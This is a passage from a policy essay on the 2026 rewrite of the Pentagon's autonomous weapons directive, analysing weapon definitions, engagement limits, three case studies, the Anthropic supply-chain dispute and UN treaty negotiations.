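*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's 2026 request would cut two-thirds of the budget of DOT&E, the office that found the Q-53's trouble with mortar volleys. A standard that calls for testing against adaptive adversaries does little good without funding for people to play that role.

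### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, to speed up the use of AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists robust, steerable and controllable systems among its aims. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also puts the deadline in early September. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the one to consult.

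The argument over the rewrite is largely about what counts as an autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy* argues that people still picture a drone or a missile, but the decision to strike is moving into software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many weapons at once. It proposes counting any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human action. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also sees a gap, because the term has no agreed meaning, but prefers to update the existing definitions.

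Widening the definition makes sense for software that chooses targets. If a commander set a program like Maven to send its recommendations straight to the launchers, the program would be selecting the targets, regardless of which weapon was used. But the think tank would also include any agent whose actions can lead to destruction. That could cover a program that schedules fuel deliveries, and three senior officials cannot carefully review all such software.

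Another, less discussed weakness in the definitions is that a weapon counts as semi-autonomous, and is exempt from the senior review, if nobody intends it to work in an autonomous mode. Its software may still be able to find its own targets, with that function switched off. Commanders need approval to switch it on, but doing so could take only one line in a software update, made under pressure in the middle of a war. Testing such a weapon in both modes from the start would cost more but could avoid a rushed decision later.

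### Limits that keep a weapon inside its envelope

A commander who cannot watch every attack can still restrict the conditions in which the weapon attacks. The directive requires that a weapon finish its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator before going on. There are five useful kinds of limit:

| Limit | Example | What it prevents | How it can fail |
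|---|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Only missiles approaching the ship | Attacks on people and civilian objects | The software mistakes something else for a missile |
| Area | A five-kilometre square without villages | Harm outside the square | The weapon loses track of its own position |
| Duration | Ten minutes | Reliance on old information | Conditions change within ten minutes |
| Number of attacks | One per drone | Repeats of the same mistake | The only attack is the mistake |
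| Automatic shutdown | Stop if navigation fails | Use outside the tested range | The detector misses the change, or the enemy sets it off |

The limits on duration and number are the most dependable, because a timer and a counter work even when the software is completely wrong about the situation. A limit on the type of target depends on the same recognition software that may be failing. Automatic shutdown depends on a detector, which brings the usual problems with false alarms.

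Limits on number matter most for weapons that share software, because every copy can make the same mistake. Suppose an unforeseen change makes 60% of a drone's attacks wrong. If a unit launches 100 drones together, about 60 attacks go wrong. If it launches ten, checks the results and stops when it sees the fault, about six do. Smaller launches take longer and sacrifice surprise, and they require somebody to be able to see what the first ten drones hit.

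### A ship's gun against missiles

Many warships carry a fast-firing gun with its own radar, such as the American Phalanx, as a last defence against missiles. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it finds, tracks and shoots at incoming objects by itself. It hits missiles reliably only over the last kilometre or two. A missile at 300 metres per second covers 1,500 metres in five seconds, and one at 900 metres per second takes less than two, so nobody can approve each shot.

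The gun treats a fast object closing on the ship as a missile. An enemy can do little to exploit this, because a real missile has to approach fast to hit the ship. The enemy can make the missile swerve, which may cause the gun to miss but does not cause it to shoot at somebody else.

The more dangerous assumption is that nothing friendly is in the line of fire. Only the gun's own side can make that assumption false. On 25 February 1991, the frigate USS Jarrett was sailing near the battleship USS Missouri when an Iraqi missile approached. The Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. The Jarrett's Phalanx fired at the chaff, and some of its rounds hit the Missouri.

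A human on the loop is appropriate for this weapon. The captain should switch on the automatic mode only under threat and block the gun from firing in directions where friendly ships and aircraft are moving, and a sailor should be ready to stop it. The magazine also limits firing to about 20 seconds. The directive exempts such a gun from senior review, which is reasonable because it shoots at objects about to hit the ship. The exemption would be much harder to defend for a long-range missile under the same automatic control, because the missile could be among airliners by the time it arrives.

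### A radar that fires back without approval

A counterbattery radar has no weapon, so the directive does not cover it. If engineers linked it to a gun that fired at each location the radar reported, the combined system would be an autonomous weapon because it would select and attack targets without an operator.

The same radar track could lead to two different legal results. If the software projects the shell's path forwards so that a gun can shoot the shell down over the base, the weapon is defending an installation against equipment, and it is exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises it. If the software instead traces the path back to the launch point and the weapon shells that spot, it is firing at a place where there are people and isn't intercepting anything. On a plain reading of the text, that use needs the review.

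The laws of motion behind the calculation are fixed, but most of its other assumptions depend on what other people do. The enemy decides whether to fire guided rounds or volleys, and whether to drive away after firing. Civilians decide where to shelter. An air force can unintentionally increase the number of false targets by opening a runway nearby.

The version of the Q-53 radar tested in 2015 sometimes reported weapons that did not exist. If it had been linked to a gun around the clock in its normal mode, it would have fired at these false targets about 1.4 times a day, or 12 times a day near an airfield.

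A person should therefore approve each counterfire mission in or near any inhabited area, with live video of the place if possible. Automatic fire could be acceptable over an empty stretch of desert that somebody has checked, for a short period and with a cap on the number of missions. At the normal 2015 rate of 0.7 false targets per 12 hours, the expected number in a two-hour period is 0.7 × 2 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.12, or about one in every nine such periods. The shells would land where nobody lives, so if the enemy launcher had already left, they would only waste ammunition.

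### A drone that hunts after losing its link

The hardest of the three cases is a drone that looks for military vehicles by itself after jamming cuts its radio link. Its classification depends largely on what the operator did before the link failed. If the operator had already picked a particular truck, the directive treats the drone as semi-autonomous because it is carrying out a human decision. If the drone goes on to look for any truck of that type, it is autonomous, and without a link it cannot be operator-supervised. Under the rule that a weapon must stop or ask for input, the drone can only stop, because it cannot contact an operator.

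Other people can change nearly every condition that the designers assumed. Crews can weld cages to their tanks so that the software fails to detect them. They can also drive civilian lorries, and the software may then begin to treat such lorries as targets after its next retraining. A vehicle's shape does not show whether it is carrying wounded soldiers or people who have surrendered.

Even the limit on where the drone may attack can fail. An enemy who jams the drone's radio will often jam or falsify satellite navigation too, so the drone's navigation system may show it inside the permitted area when it is over the next village. The drone needs a second way to find its position, such as matching the ground below against stored images, and should stop attacking if the two methods give different positions.

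The speed of traffic suggests how long the drone should be free to search. At 40 kilometres an hour, a vehicle crosses a five-kilometre square in seven and a half minutes. If the commander knows only that the square had no civilian vehicles at launch, that information may be useless ten minutes later. A longer search is defensible only where something keeps civilians out, such as open sea or a front line that all residents have fled.

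A drone that loses the link to its operator can reasonably complete an attack the operator has already chosen. It might also search for targets for a few minutes in a strip of ground that holds only soldiers, provided that it can attack only once and the search ends automatically. In a town, or among traffic that could include refugees, it should fly home or come down harmlessly.

### The military case for more autonomy

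These restrictions have drawbacks that give armed forces good reasons to resist some of them. *Defining Autonomy* calls the radio link the shared weakness of today's drones, most of which become useless when jamming, hills or distance cut it. A typical Ukrainian or Russian strike also takes three to six people for each small drone, so neither army can send many more drones without many more trained soldiers. Each task that a machine takes over near the front also spares soldiers the risk of being shot. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the effort to recover its two crew members took 155 aircraft.

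Saturation attacks are the best case for letting defensive weapons fire without human approval of each interception. If 20 missiles reach a ship's defences within one minute and an officer needs ten seconds to approve each interception, the officer can approve only six, and the other 14 missiles are not intercepted. Adding officers helps only if they can divide the missiles among themselves without confusion. An enemy who knows that a ship requires approval can send too many missiles for the officers to approve every interception in time.

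Jamming justifies letting a drone complete an attack that an operator chose, but it does less to justify letting the drone hunt for new targets. Jammers are often most effective close to the target, so autonomy in the last part of the attack solves much of the problem. Fibre-optic cable has also let pilots in both armies keep control under jamming, though it reduces the drone's range and adds weight.

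*Defining Autonomy* argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because a rival, Russia, is learning from each fight. Its evidence is the V2U, a Russian attack drone, but its account of Russian autonomy is somewhat inconsistent. It describes Russia as fielding fully autonomous systems, then elsewhere concludes that nobody has yet fielded true autonomy from start to finish and that Russia has come closest. Still, a country that refuses even to experiment with autonomy will discover its weaknesses when an enemy exploits them.

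Competition is a better reason to test early than to lower the standard. A military gains little by being first to field a drone that a coat of paint can defeat. The think tank seems to accept much of this, since it wants the experiments run in American training exercises and wants systematic study of where the software fails.

### Who sets the limits in Washington

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a policy requiring suppliers to let the military put their AI models to "any lawful use", Liang reports. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to remove safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

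*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reports that a federal court in California ruled that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation, but an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

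The dispute mixes up two questions about the control of weapons: who decides what a weapon may be used for, and who knows when its software is likely to fail. Governments have a strong claim to decide how weapons are used because, unlike companies, they answer for wars. But the company may know more than its customer about the software's limits. A supplier's warning that a model is not reliable enough to choose targets is useful evidence even to an official who thinks the supplier should have no veto.

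The June memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). It also bars suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a system in use without federal knowledge and approval, according to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells software to the government. This protects a force from a supplier who switches off its weapons. But a supplier who finds a dangerous fault also has to wait for permission to correct it, so approval needs to be fast.

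The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft on 10 June that would write much of Directive 3000.09 into law. Liang describes the draft as friendly to autonomous weapons, with a call to "maximize uses" of the technology. But it would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that systems keep records of how they selected targets. Read strictly, those requirements would rule out drones that hunt for targets without a communications link.

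The Senate committee's draft would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon and would create a central record of failures and near misses. The record may be the most useful part, because when one unit's drone nearly attacks an ambulance, every other unit with that drone needs to know. The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. It was uncertain whether the Senate's text would become law.

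Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. The command is meant to deal with a purchasing system that cannot keep pace with technology, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that guidance issued two months later sets near-term deadlines for establishing it. A single command for all the services could shorten the update cycle by collecting reports of failures in one place, but it could equally end up measuring its success by the number of drones delivered.

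### A treaty or voluntary rules

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. Since 2021 it has recommended banning those that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow others under human supervision, with limits on their targets and on where, how long and at what scale they are used. In August 2026 it published a working paper on what a binding agreement should contain (ICRC, 2026).

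A ban on unpredictable weapons needs careful wording, because no weapon is fully predictable against an enemy who adapts. A more useful test is whether a commander can foresee who might be hurt when the weapon operates outside the conditions it was designed for. A ship's gun may meet a missile that swerves in a way nobody foresaw, but the captain can predict that if the gun fails, some rounds will fall into the sea and the missile may hit. Nobody can make a similar prediction for a drone that misreads the traffic in a town.

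Governments discussed a treaty on AI weapons in Geneva in November 2026, at a conference on the UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding agreement. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that they had asked for 25 days of negotiation and a draft in 2027. Peru's ambassador proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days in each of the next two years. Løvold also reports that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject in late October.

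Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports the campaign's own count from during the UN arms conference. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) more cautiously describes the same 98 states as supporting a binding agreement or being open to negotiating one.

The convention works by consensus, so the objections of a few states were enough to block a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers these weapons. On 21 November the conference agreed that a group of government experts would draft an international text in 2027 and 2028, but left open whether it will be binding. The Swiss hosts called this a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear treaty mandate.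 On 24 November, Red Cross president Mirjana Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the fighting beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

The law of war already applies, as Russia and the United States say, but it leaves each commander to judge how long a weapon may search or how wide an area it may cover. Agreed limits would make those judgements easier to check. Voluntary rules are quicker to agree on and to update as the technology changes, but governments can also drop them more quickly. A single presidential memorandum ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09.

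A treaty would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that needs approval for each attack may look exactly like one that does not, and a software update can quickly turn the first into the second. States could agree to keep records of each attack and open them to investigators after an incident. This would not prevent cheating in wartime, but it would give governments a way to prove their restraint.
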